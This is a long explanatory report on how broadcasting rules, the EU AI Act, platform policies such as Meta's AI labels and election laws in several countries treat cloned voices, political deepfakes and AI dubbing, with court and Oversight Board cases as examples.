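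For the voices of real people, the Commission's argument seems more convincing. A one-sentence spoken disclosure takes up a few seconds of a podcast, and listeners who found out later that the presenters had never had the conversation could reasonably feel cheated. The broadcasters' objection is stronger for realistic images of invented places or objects, which don't attribute words to anyone.

### Labels and permission

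Consent doesn't remove the duty to label. Deployers are fully exempt from labelling deepfakes only when the law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works get a lighter form of disclosure. Neither provision mentions permission from the person depicted. This makes sense because the label protects listeners, and the mayor can't waive that protection for them by consenting to the use of her voice.

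A label also does not make unlawful content lawful. If the political consultant opened the fabricated confession with a clear spoken disclaimer, he would have met only the labelling duty. The Commission points out that deployers must also comply with laws protecting people's images and voices, and that they need a legal basis under data protection law to process personal data about an identifiable living person. Bontcheva and colleagues likewise treat any legal requirement to get consent as separate from the label. The mayor could therefore still take action over the clip. If she reported it to a platform as illegal, the platform would have to judge it under the law she said it broke, and the label should not affect the decision.

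## What do platforms label, and what do they remove?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, mostly labels misleading synthetic speech. It removes a clip only if the clip also breaks another rule, such as its ban on hate speech or on false information about where to vote. Meta largely chose this policy itself, because the EU AI Act doesn't require a platform to label a deepfake that somebody else made and posted.

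Outsiders know Meta's system mainly through the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on those posts, as the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains, but it can reject the Board's wider recommendations. In its 2025 decision *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, the Board said that its own rulings contained the most detailed information on Meta's labels and asked Meta to publish an explanation.

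### Three labels

Meta automatically applies the mildest label, "AI Info", to still images whose metadata shows that an AI tool made them. It admitted in the Oversight Board case *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* that it can't do this for audio or video, so it relies on uploaders to disclose them. Meta requires users to disclose digitally created or altered video that is photorealistic and audio that sounds realistic, and says it may penalise those who don't. But people who fake a recording to ruin someone's reputation are unlikely to disclose it.

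Meta's "High Risk" label applies when content carries a "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" about something of public importance and there are reliable indicators that someone created or altered it digitally. The label reads "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real." If the indicators point to AI, Meta uses the "High Risk AI" label, which drops "may have been" and states that the content was created or altered with AI.

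The "AI Info" label depends only on how someone made the content, much like Australia's rule on synthetic radio hosts. The High Risk labels depend on what people will believe and how much it matters, which is closer to Ofcom's rule against materially misleading an audience. Content can get a plain High Risk label without involving AI, so the edit that removes "not" could get one even if a producer cut the word by hand.

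Only Meta's in-house policy teams, not its ordinary moderators or automated systems, can apply a High Risk label, and only after human review, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). The decision's published summary, *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, notes that content rarely reaches those teams.

None of the three labels makes Meta show a post to fewer people or stop recommending it. Users who try to reshare a post with a High Risk label may see a warning first, though not if the post is a Facebook reel or an Instagram story.

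Outside the United States, Meta works with independent fact-checkers and may reduce the distribution of posts they rate "False" or "Altered". (In January 2025, it announced that it was replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes.) Once a clip carries one of Meta's AI labels, fact-checkers can't rate it for being inauthentic, though they can still rate a separate false claim in it. If Meta labelled the fabricated confession, a fact-checker could no longer limit its spread by showing that the voice was a clone. They would have to show that the mayor hadn't taken the bribe, which is much harder.

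### Which harms lead to removal

Meta removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, and relies on outside experts to identify such cases. It also removes false information that interferes with voting or a census. Its list of prohibited falsehoods about voting covers when and where people can vote and who is eligible to vote or stand for office.

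Meta's other standards, including those on hateful conduct, fraud, and bullying and harassment, also apply to synthetic speech. The bullying policy protects some people from "unwanted manipulated imagery", but Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) confirms that adult public figures don't get this protection. The protection is narrow even for private adults. In Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company said the rule didn't cover fabricating or misrepresenting what someone did.

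So the mayor can't get the confession removed by proving that it is fabricated. Under the misinformation rules, she can expect at most a High Risk AI label. If a clip in the same cloned voice gave residents the wrong voting date, Meta would remove it, as it would a typed post with the same false date.

### How the rule came to cover audio

Meta's earlier rule, adopted in 2020, was stricter but covered much less. It called for removing AI-made video that showed people saying words they hadn't said. It didn't cover audio on its own, edits made without AI, or video of people doing things they hadn't done. Facebook's announcement at the time also exempted videos edited only to omit or reorder words, which would have allowed the "not" edit.

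Meta left up a misleading video of President Joe Biden because its policy covered only videos that were made with AI and showed people saying things they hadn't said. In the original footage, from the 2022 midterm elections, Biden placed an "I Voted" sticker above his granddaughter's chest at her request. Someone looped the moment, without using AI, so that he seemed to be groping her, and added a caption calling him a "sick pedophile".

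In February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that Meta had applied its rule correctly but called the rule "incoherent", according to CyberScoop's *Meta’s Oversight Board slams company policies for manipulated media* (2024). Experts had told the Board that ordinary editing was common and could mislead people just as badly. The Board wanted the policy to cover audio, edits made by any method, and false depictions of conduct. It also wanted Meta to label such content in most cases instead of removing it, partly to avoid suppressing satire. The Board argued in its announcement that labels might also work better at scale than fact-checking, whose coverage varies between languages and markets.

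David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the preference for labels but warned that overusing them "may fatigue users". European broadcasters later made a similar complaint about the AI Act. At Meta, though, the cases since 2024 have mostly involved missing labels.

### The Kurdish recording

The most relevant case for synthetic speech began in October 2024, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election in Iraqi Kurdistan. The region's two dominant parties, the Kurdistan Democratic Party (KDP) and the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), fought a civil war in the 1990s. A news outlet affiliated with the KDP posted a two-minute audio clip to its Facebook page, which had about four million followers. The caption described the clip as a recorded conversation in which two leading PUK politicians, the brothers Bafel and Qubad Talabani, discussed their "sinister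 plans" to rig the vote.

In the clip, one man says that their side is guaranteed at least 30 seats but must get rid of 11 seats that the KDP has been using to its advantage. The other agrees and says they must make it look as if they won the seats legitimately. The clip had an English voiceover and subtitles in English and Sorani Kurdish. The Board thought the English may have been meant for diplomats and election observers.

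The post drew about 200,000 views. One user reported it on the day it appeared, but Meta's systems closed the report without human review. A separate system for spotting posts about to go viral also flagged it, then dropped it because it wasn't spreading fast enough. Meta closed a second user's report too, then rejected that user's appeal based on an automated classifier's score. The user then took the case to the Board.

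Meanwhile, Meta's election team found three other posts with the same audio, on the outlet's Facebook and Instagram pages and on the KDP's Facebook page. Meta asked a news organisation outside the region and one of its partner organisations whether the recording was genuine. They pointed out that the conversation was stilted and lacked the rhythm of natural speech, that the background sound was disjointed, and that AI detection tools had rated it suspect. Meta put a High Risk label on the three posts but left the fourth, which users had reported, unlabelled.

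Meta explained that some posts might include the audio to debunk or condemn it, and that labelling every copy could confuse people. The Board was not convinced. After the Biden decision, Meta had promised to label all identical copies of manipulated media, and the Board called Meta's failure to do so here "incoherent and unjustifiable". Meta's worry also seems overstated, since the label describes the recording and would be just as accurate on a post that debunked it. In Meta's defence, the three posts it labelled had more than 1.5 million views between them, far more than the one it missed, though many people may have seen them before Meta labelled them.

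Even consistent labelling would not have helped many Kurdish readers, because Meta hadn't translated the label into Sorani Kurdish, a language users can choose for Facebook. The Board told Meta to show labels in the language each user has chosen. It also criticised the company for relying on outsiders to assess suspicious audio and for having no Kurdish-speaking fact-checkers available during the election.

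The outlet told the Board that it had shared the clip as local news, without comment, after a political party released it. A British broadcaster that did the same would still have been responsible for the clip under Ofcom's rules. The outlet's motives didn't affect the outcome on Facebook, because the High Risk test is based on the content and its likely effect.

The Board considered a label, rather than removal, the proportionate response to the clip, even though it was probably a forgery and accused two politicians of election fraud days before a vote. The clip had the same purpose as the fabricated confession and came at a worse moment, so the confession would presumably stay up too.

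### Old footage, new sound

The Duterte decision concerned real footage with a false soundtrack. In March 2025, after the arrest of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, a Facebook user reshared a video of an unrelated protest in Serbia that was presented as a show of support for Duterte in the Netherlands. Someone had added chants of "Duterte!" and a patriotic Filipino song. The original post had about 100,000 views.

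The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video should stay up, but found that it should have had a High Risk label. Fact-checkers had already rated several similar videos false. Meta's matching software applies such a rating only to identical or nearly identical posts, and this one didn't qualify, partly because some of the others had different audio. The Board thought the video was close enough. If a different song is enough to prevent a match, people can avoid a fact-check by changing the music.

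The Israel-Iran decision of March 2026 involved no speech, but it shows how slowly Meta decides whether to apply a High Risk label. In June 2025, two days into the war between the two countries, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. It got more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no human reviewed their reports, and fact-checkers never got to it in their queue. Meta's policy team examined the video only after the Board selected the case, and then decided that too much time had passed for a label to be worthwhile.

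The Oversight Board ruled that the video should have carried a High Risk AI label. Nine reports about the video had not led to its removal, but the Board's questions prompted Meta to investigate the page, which had been eligible to earn money through the company's Stars programme. Meta then disabled three accounts for fake engagement and inauthenticity, which took down both the page and the video.

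The Board made seven recommendations. It asked Meta for a separate Community Standard on AI-generated content, far more frequent High Risk labels, and better detection tools, including for audio. It also asked Meta to attach watermarks and provenance information to everything its AI tools create, and to explain the penalties for people who don't disclose AI-generated content. In a later commentary, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026), the Board argued that the platforms' business model, which depends on engagement, helps sustain deceptive wartime content.

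### The September 2026 decisions

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down two AI-generated videos. One falsely showed a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees, and the other mocked a young Muslim health campaigner. The Board ordered the first removed as hate speech and the second as bullying, not because they were fake. Constantin (2026) quotes the Board's general verdict that Meta's rules are "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rise of AI-generated content, in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

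The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) points out that local politicians and activists often lack the resources to respond to a deepfake. A councillor may have only her Facebook page for issuing a denial, while a president can quickly get one on the news.

Constantin counts nine recommendations across the two cases. Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, counts twelve, nine of them in the councillor's case. The main ones would have Meta:

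- use High Risk labels in more situations, and publish more about how it uses AI labels
- show posts with High Risk labels lower in people's feeds
- put a warning screen in front of some AI-generated content
- impose tougher penalties on accounts that repeatedly share misleading AI content
- extend the rule on unwanted manipulated imagery to private people falsely shown saying or doing something.

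The Oversight Board also asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report, according to Bell's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes* (2026).

Showing labelled posts lower in the feed would probably change the most, because a High Risk label currently doesn't affect a post's reach. It would also make mistakes more harmful. If Meta wrongly labels a genuine recording of a politician admitting to something, people who see the post can still listen and judge it for themselves, but fewer people would see it if it were also moved down the feed.

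Handling reports faster matters as much as widening the conditions for the High Risk label. The label requires human review, so wider conditions won't help if no reviewer sees the post. In the Kurdish, Haifa and councillor cases, no human at Meta reviewed users' reports before the Board got involved.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) wants Meta to lower the threshold for labeling. In a comment on a Hungarian case, it argues that Meta should label content whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That standard would probably cover the "not" edit. A company with billions of users might not consider a false report about one library a "particularly high risk", but the report could mislead a significant part of the city.

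Meta welcomed the campaigner decision the day it was issued and promised to comply within seven days. It also promised to act on identical content in the same context where technically possible. It delayed its response to the recommendations until it had reviewed them, which Constantin reports it had 60 days to do.

### YouTube, TikTok and X

Other large platforms have different rules for what they label and what they remove. They revise these rules often, so details from 2024 or earlier may have changed.

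In March 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that viewers could easily mistake for a real person, place or event, including content that made a real person appear to say something they hadn't. Obviously unrealistic scenes and minor edits were exempt. YouTube usually put the label in the video's description, but displayed it on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as elections and health. Unlike Meta's High Risk labels, the requirement applied regardless of the content's importance, so it would have covered a mayor's cloned voice announcing the library's opening hours.

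TikTok's 2024 guidelines also required creators to label realistic AI-generated content, and banned some content even if it was labeled. Creators couldn't falsely show a public figure making an endorsement, or use a private adult's likeness without permission. The ban on fake endorsements gave politicians some protection that Meta's rule on manipulated imagery doesn't offer.

X, then called Twitter, took a third approach in 2020. It considered whether media was synthetic or manipulated, whether the user had shared it deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Twitter was likely to remove posts that met all three conditions and might label those that met only one or two. It didn't require disclosure, so users could break its rule only by deceiving people. On YouTube or TikTok, a creator who didn't mean to deceive anyone could still break the rules by forgetting to tick a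 box.

The platforms also differ in what they offer the person depicted. In June 2024, YouTube started letting people file privacy complaints to request the removal of synthetic content that imitated their face or voice. It said it would consider whether the content was realistic, whether it was parody, and whether it showed a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. The mayor could have used this procedure against the fabricated confession without having to show that it would deceive the public. The Scottish councillor reported the fake video of herself to Facebook and then appealed, but no human reviewed it either time.

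## What do election rules forbid or require?

Election rules on synthetic speech follow three main models. India lets campaigns use it if they label it. Brazil and South Korea ban much of it during a campaign, even when it is labeled. Many American states punish people who use it to deceive voters shortly before a vote. Several of these rules apply only for a set number of days, so it may be a crime in May to publish a clip that was legal to publish in January.

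### India's labels

The Election Commission of India issued its current rules on 24 October 2025, during the campaign for the Bihar state election. Joy (2025) reports in *Contaminating level-playing field* that parties must put a label such as "AI-Generated" on any synthetic image, audio or video they use for campaigning. The label must cover at least 10% of the visible area or, for audio, the first 10% of the running time. The metadata or caption must name whoever generated the content. Parties must also keep records of everything they make with AI, including the creator's details and timestamps, so the Commission can check them. If misleading synthetic content turns up on a party's official accounts, the party has three hours to take it down.

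A percentage is easy to check but works poorly for short audio. The label would last six seconds in the mayor's one-minute statement, enough for a sentence, but only one second in a ten-second clip. Anyone who trims the opening before forwarding the clip also removes the label.

According to Joy, the advisory also prohibits parties from publishing or forwarding content that is unlawful and misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, in a way "reasonably likely to mislead or deceive the electorate". Lack of consent isn't enough by itself, because the content must also be likely to mislead voters. The prohibition probably wouldn't apply if a party published the translation the mayor hadn't approved with a proper label, since voters would learn what she really said. It probably wouldn't cover the joke about geese either, but the fabricated confession meets both conditions.

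The combination leaves a gap when the candidate consents. She could let her own party pass off a clone as a live speech in a language she doesn't speak, and although voters would be misled, only the labelling duty would prohibit this. The word "unlawful" might narrow the prohibition further, because a party could argue that it covers only clips that also break some other law. Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025) omits that word from its summary, which may be closer to what the Commission intended.

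The Commission relied on its constitutional power over elections, and the advisory remains in force for all elections until further orders, Business Today reports. Neither account mentions a fine. Election officials in Tamil Nadu repeated the labelling and three-hour rules for the 2026 state election and told advertisers to get their ads certified, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Conditions For AI Generated Content For Polls*. Recognised parties had to submit ads at least three days before broadcast and other applicants at least seven, and a committee was to decide within 48 hours. In Britain, Ofcom never approves broadcasts in advance. Certification could catch a fabricated confession before anyone hears it only if the forger submits the recording for review.

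### Brazil's ban, even with permission

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, the TSE, both writes detailed election rules and judges cases under them. It requires campaigns to state prominently that AI-made content is synthetic and which technology they used. It prohibits deepfakes even if they are labelled. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to help or harm a candidacy, "even with authorization". The English text of that clause appears in the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), and the court's 2024 resolution already contained the same words.

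If the mayor were running for re-election in Brazil, her campaign could therefore break the law by using the translation, even though she approved it. Permission is a weak safeguard in campaign advertising because the person depicted is often the candidate who benefits from the fake, and that candidate's permission does not protect voters or opponents.

During the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, candidate Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him in AI-altered speech. A judge fined him 15,000 reais. The regional court cancelled the fine because it didn't think the video could help or harm his candidacy, but Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) restored it. Leitão argued that the video was obviously humorous and too crudely edited to fool anyone. In May 2026 the TSE unanimously rejected his appeal,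 ruling that the prohibition is "objective" and that nobody has to prove a clip could mislead voters.

Four months later the court made realism part of the definition. At a party convention in July, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro had launched his presidential campaign with a synthetic video of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro. The elder Bolsonaro had been convicted of leading a coup attempt and was barred from making public statements. According to AFP's *Brazil's Flavio Bolsonaro cleared after AI video of father backing election bid* (2026), the replica began, "This is a simulation of my image and voice created using artificial intelligence", then asked the crowd to welcome Flávio. Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers said he hadn't authorised the video.

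The parties supporting President Lula asked the court to act against the replica. Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign replied that a clearly labelled simulation should not count as a deepfake, according to The Next Web's *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*. A definition that Justice André Mendonça proposed in August would have helped that argument. It covered content realistic enough to produce "a false perception of authenticity" (translated from the Portuguese text in Agência Brasil's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE*, 2026). Arguably, a replica that is labelled at the start does not produce that perception.

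On 1 September the court ruled that a deepfake must be realistic enough to simulate a real recording and, by five votes to two, that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) explains that streaming a convention online does not automatically make an endorsement there early campaigning, and that judges must consider its content, language, audience and context. The court refused, by four votes to three, to act against the video. AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the majority based this decision on the setting, a private event before the official candidacy, rather than on the spoken disclosure. It is therefore still unclear whether a campaign ad could use a realistic clone that introduces itself as a clone.

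The September definition is also hard to reconcile with the Leitão decision. Leitão's defence was that his video didn't look real, and he would have a better chance with it now, although a court can in principle decide whether a video looks real without deciding whether it would change anyone's mind. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the decision against Leitão, was in the minority in September on both the convention video and the limit to electoral propaganda.

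Brazil's rules are stricter still around election day. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), adopted in March, prohibits new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. The ban applies even to labelled content and covers reposting and paid promotion. Platforms must remove such content immediately, on their own initiative or on a court's order. One argument for the blackout is that a candidate has no time to answer a fake released on the eve of a vote. However, the ban also covers synthetic speech that the candidate has approved, such as a translation.

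The March resolution also lets a judge shift the burden of proof if a complainant would find it too difficult to show that a clip is synthetic. The person responsible for the clip must then explain how and at what stages they used AI and show that the information is true. This would help the mayor against the fabricated confession, because a Brazilian judge could require the publisher to show that the mayor took a bribe, whereas on Facebook a fact-checker might have to show that she didn't. The same rule could be unfair to somebody who publishes a genuine leaked recording and can't prove where it came from.

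Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reports that the September ruling could affect more than 50 pending cases, including some over simulated endorsements and invented opinion polls. Later that month, the court ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake video linking President Lula's son to a social security scandal, or pay a fine, according to Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports that researchers have found 403 electoral decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% rise in 2026. Those figures measure litigation, so they can't show how many fakes circulated, especially as the rules on electoral propaganda don't apply to messages that individuals exchange privately or in restricted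 groups.

### South Korea's 90 days

South Korea's ban is longer, starting 90 days before election day. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act prohibits making, editing, distributing, screening or posting AI-made sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for election campaigning. Open Net Korea (2025), a digital rights group, quotes the provision in the constitutional complaint it filed against the ban in October 2025. The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, with a maximum penalty of seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $37,000, according to The Korea Times (2024).

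The quoted text makes no exception for consent, and labelling the content doesn't make it legal during the 90 days before an election. Daum's *Deepfakes, real votes* explains that campaigns may use realistic AI content before then if they clearly label it. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, a campaign could have legally played a labelled clone of its own candidate's voice until early March, but not after that.

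The ban covers only realistic content, but the election commission interprets that limit strictly. In April 2025 it told the companies running the country's main websites that a deepfake election video breaks the law if voters could possibly misunderstand it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Under that interpretation, the parody about geese might be safe only because voters know that libraries don't lend to geese, and a subtler parody would be risky.

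During the 2025 presidential election, South Korea's election commission filed its first complaint under the ban on deepfake electioneering. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the accusations covered 35 posts with images of candidates in prison uniforms and ten YouTube videos in which AI-generated announcers presented news-style reports for or against particular candidates. A South Korean campaign can break this law with a synthetic voice that doesn't imitate a real person, whereas India's prohibition applies only when a person is misrepresented.

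The penalties so far look much smaller than the maximum. In December 2025 the commission reported fines of 5 million won (about $3,400) each for two people in a small city. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described this as the first time the law was enforced. Before the 2026 local elections, the prime minister promised to punish offenders as severely as the law allows, The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. But officials told Daum that people often shared manipulated content in closed online spaces, where the ban was hard to enforce.

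### Two American statutes

American state laws usually require prosecutors to prove more. Many apply to "materially deceptive" media, which generally means a realistic fake that would lead a reasonable person to believe someone said or did something they didn't. Texas passed an early law against election deepfakes in 2019, and Michigan passed one in 2023 that uses the "materially deceptive" wording. The table shows both laws as passed.

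| Element | Texas, 2019 | Michigan, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Video only | Image, audio or video |
| Must AI have made it? | No | Yes |
| Period before an election | 30 days | 90 days |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | Knowledge that it is false, and intent to harm a candidate and to change votes by deception |
| Likely effect | No separate test | A reasonable person would believe it, and it is likely to cause the intended harm |
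| Does a disclaimer make it lawful? | No such exception | Yes, if it states that the speech or conduct did not occur |
| Maximum for a first offence | One year in jail and a $4,000 fine | 90 days in jail and a $500 fine |

Texas's law would not cover the fabricated confession, because the clip has no picture. Michigan's would if the mayor were a candidate and somebody released the clip without a disclaimer in the 90 days before the election, knowing it was false and intending to turn voters against her. If a producer made a video version of the "not" edit by cutting the word by hand, Michigan's law wouldn't apply, because AI played no part. Texas's might, if a court accepted that the altered sentence was an "action" that never took place.

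Neither law covers an honest translation, because its maker doesn't intend to deceive anyone. This is the main advantage an intent requirement has over Brazil's ban. But prosecutors must then prove the intent of a forger who is often anonymous, and voters who believe the clip are misled whatever the motive. Even with intent requirements and disclaimers, such laws restrict political speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects, and opponents have challenged California's law in court.

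### The Biden robocall

The best-known American case shows that the law can treat a cloned voice, a phone call and a lie about voting very differently. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. It used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and told them to save their votes for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped them from voting then. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping a write-in campaign for Biden.

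Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls and paid a magician in New Orleans $150 to make the recording. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign denied any involvement. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls. Callers who use them therefore generally need prior consent from the people they phone. This consent is different from the permission that India's advisory mentions. Biden's approval of the use of his voice would not have made the calls lawful, and a caller who had the recipients' consent could have cloned his voice without asking him and still complied with this rule.

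In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. He could have received the same fine if a human impressionist had voiced the calls. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for felony voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Juries don't give reasons, but the defence made two arguments that didn't depend on whether the voice sounded real. It argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national Democratic Party hadn't sanctioned it, and that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden wasn't on the ballot and the message never gave his name.

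A law on synthetic speech might not have changed the outcome. Texas's law covers only video. Michigan's covers audio, but a jury would have had to decide whether Kramer meant to change votes by deception, and his claim that he meant to give a warning might have created enough doubt. South Korea's ban requires a campaign purpose, which he could also have disputed.

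## When may a person be made to speak another language?

In most places, publishing an accurate translation in the speaker's own cloned voice is lawful. The EU generally requires a label, and Brazil and South Korea can forbid candidates to use such translations during a campaign. Most of these rules depend more on how the voice was made than on whether the translation is accurate, even though a mistranslation can do as much harm as a forgery.

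### How a dub can change the meaning

AI dubbing software usually transcribes the original speech, translates the transcript, reads the translation aloud in a clone of the speaker's voice, adjusts the timing to fit the original recording and, for video, redraws the speaker's lips to match. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can end up in the final dub.

Suppose the mayor says, "The city will not close the Harbour Street library," in a room that echoes, and the transcription software writes "now" instead of "not". The translation software receives "The city will now close the Harbour Street library" and correctly produces *El ayuntamiento cerrará ahora la biblioteca de Harbour Street*. The clone reads this in the mayor's voice, and the lip editor makes her mouth match. Spanish speakers hear her announce the closure that she has just ruled out. This has the same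 effect as the "not" edit, but nobody intended it, and every step after transcription worked properly.

A bilingual employee who checked the Spanish against the English transcript wouldn't notice anything wrong, because the library closes in both versions. She would have to check the Spanish against the recording.

The other steps can shift the meaning even if the transcript is perfect. Translation could turn "will not" into a firm promise when the mayor only meant to describe current plans. The cloned voice may also change which words are stressed. If she stressed "Harbour Street", she may have been hinting that other libraries are less safe, and a clone that reads the sentence evenly loses that hint.

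Timing is a different problem, because the English sentence has about 13 syllables and a full Spanish version, *El ayuntamiento no cerrará la biblioteca de Harbour Street*, has about 19. The software can speed up the voice, which may make a calm speaker sound nervous, or shorten the text. *No cerraremos la biblioteca* ("We will not close the library") has ten syllables and sounds natural, but it no longer specifies which library.

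Redrawing the lips doesn't change any words, and it may make the translation more accurate, because the translator no longer has to choose words that suit the original mouth movements. But viewers recognise a dub by its mismatched lips, so when the mouth fits the Spanish, they have one less reason to suspect that the mayor never spoke it.

### The two Spanish clips under four sets of rules

The table applies the rules from the earlier sections to the two Spanish test clips, assuming neither is labeled yet. The clips are identical except that the mayor approved only one.

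| Rules | Approved translation | News outlet's unapproved translation |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's Broadcasting Code | Probably acceptable, unless the programme presents it as proof that she speaks Spanish | Probably acceptable, but she can complain of unfair treatment if it misrepresents her |
| EU AI Act | Needs a machine-readable mark, and a label if viewers could think she spoke Spanish | The same |
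| Platform policies | Meta, and YouTube and TikTok under their 2024 rules, require the uploader to disclose it; a High Risk label from Meta is unlikely | The same, but she can also file a privacy complaint with YouTube |
| Election rules, if she is a candidate | India requires a label; Brazil bans it in campaign propaganda, and South Korea bans it in campaigning for 90 days | Mostly outside these rules if the outlet is reporting and not campaigning, though Brazil's 72-hour blackout may apply |

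The mayor's approval makes little difference in the first three rows. In the fourth, her campaign can't publish the translated clip even with her approval, yet a news outlet may be free to publish the same clip without it. Her approval counts for little there because it doesn't protect voters. It matters more under general laws on voice rights and personal data.

### Why the EU's position on dubbing is unclear

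The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) contain no example of dubbing in their chapters on marking and deepfakes. Dubbing involves both translation and synthetic speech, and the nearest examples treat these differently. AI translation of text counts as a minor alteration, so the software that turns the mayor's transcript into Spanish doesn't have to mark the result. But realistic speech in a specific person's voice is on the list of changes that do need a mark.

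The most natural reading is that the finished audio needs the mark, even if an exemption covered the text at an earlier stage. This fits the Commission's approach to film, games and advertising, where only the final output of a closed production process needs marking.

The dub also needs an audible or visible label if it would falsely appear authentic to part of its audience. The Commission takes account of what audiences expect, which gives dubbing companies an argument against labelling, since viewers in Germany, Italy and Spain grew up with dubbed films and don't believe that American actors speak their language. But those viewers also expect to hear a dubbing actor. When they hear Spanish in the original speaker's own voice, their experience of dubbed films is a poor guide to what they will believe, particularly if the speaker is a politician who might well have learned Spanish.

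The speaker's consent is not enough on its own. *AI voice cloning and dubbing of creator content*, a guide from the marketing firm Make Influence, concludes that brands that dub an online creator's advertisement into other languages must disclose the cloned voice even if the creator agreed to it.

Under the voluntary Code of Practice, the publisher of a dubbed political speech would use the ordinary spoken disclaimer or visible icon. Bontcheva and colleagues wrote separate, less demanding commitments for artistic works and for published text that a person has reviewed, but the speech is neither.

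The AI Act treats written translations more leniently. Its exemption for text under editorial review covers them, so a newspaper doesn't have to label a reviewed AI translation of a reporter's article. The European Commission expects someone who knows the subject to review the text and check the facts, and doesn't accept a quick look at the spelling and grammar. The same standard would suit dubbing well, because a label shows only that the voice is synthetic, while a reviewer could catch errors such as "not" becoming "now".

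The Commission also exempts assistive technology, including custom synthetic voices, from marking when it only transforms a disabled person's own input so that they can communicate. If the mayor lost her speech to an illness and typed her statements into a system that read them in her old voice, the system wouldn't have to mark the audio. The Commission reasons that such a voice leaves the meaning unchanged. A faithful translation also leaves the meaning unchanged, so meaning alone can't explain why only the assistive voice is exempt. A better explanation may be that a person who types her statements chooses every word the voice says, which a person speaking through a translator can't do.

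The exemption for assistive voices applies to the supplier's hidden mark. On visible and audible labels, the Commission says only that changes that improve accessibility may be too minor to create a deepfake, depending on the context. A politician who uses such a voice in public would be wise to mention it.

### India's exemption for translation

India's rules for online platforms expressly exempt some translation. The country's IT ministry, MeitY, issued the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The rules cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or video that software has created or altered so that it seems real and shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. They exempt the use of computers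 "solely for improving accessibility, clarity, quality, translation" and a few similar purposes, as long as this doesn't generate, alter or manipulate "any material part" of the original.

It is unclear whether a cloned-voice dub meets that condition. The material part of the mayor's statement could be what she said about the library, which the Spanish version preserves. But one could also argue that the soundtrack is a material part of a recorded speech, and a dub replaces all of it. On that reading, the exemption would cover Spanish subtitles but not a Spanish voice.

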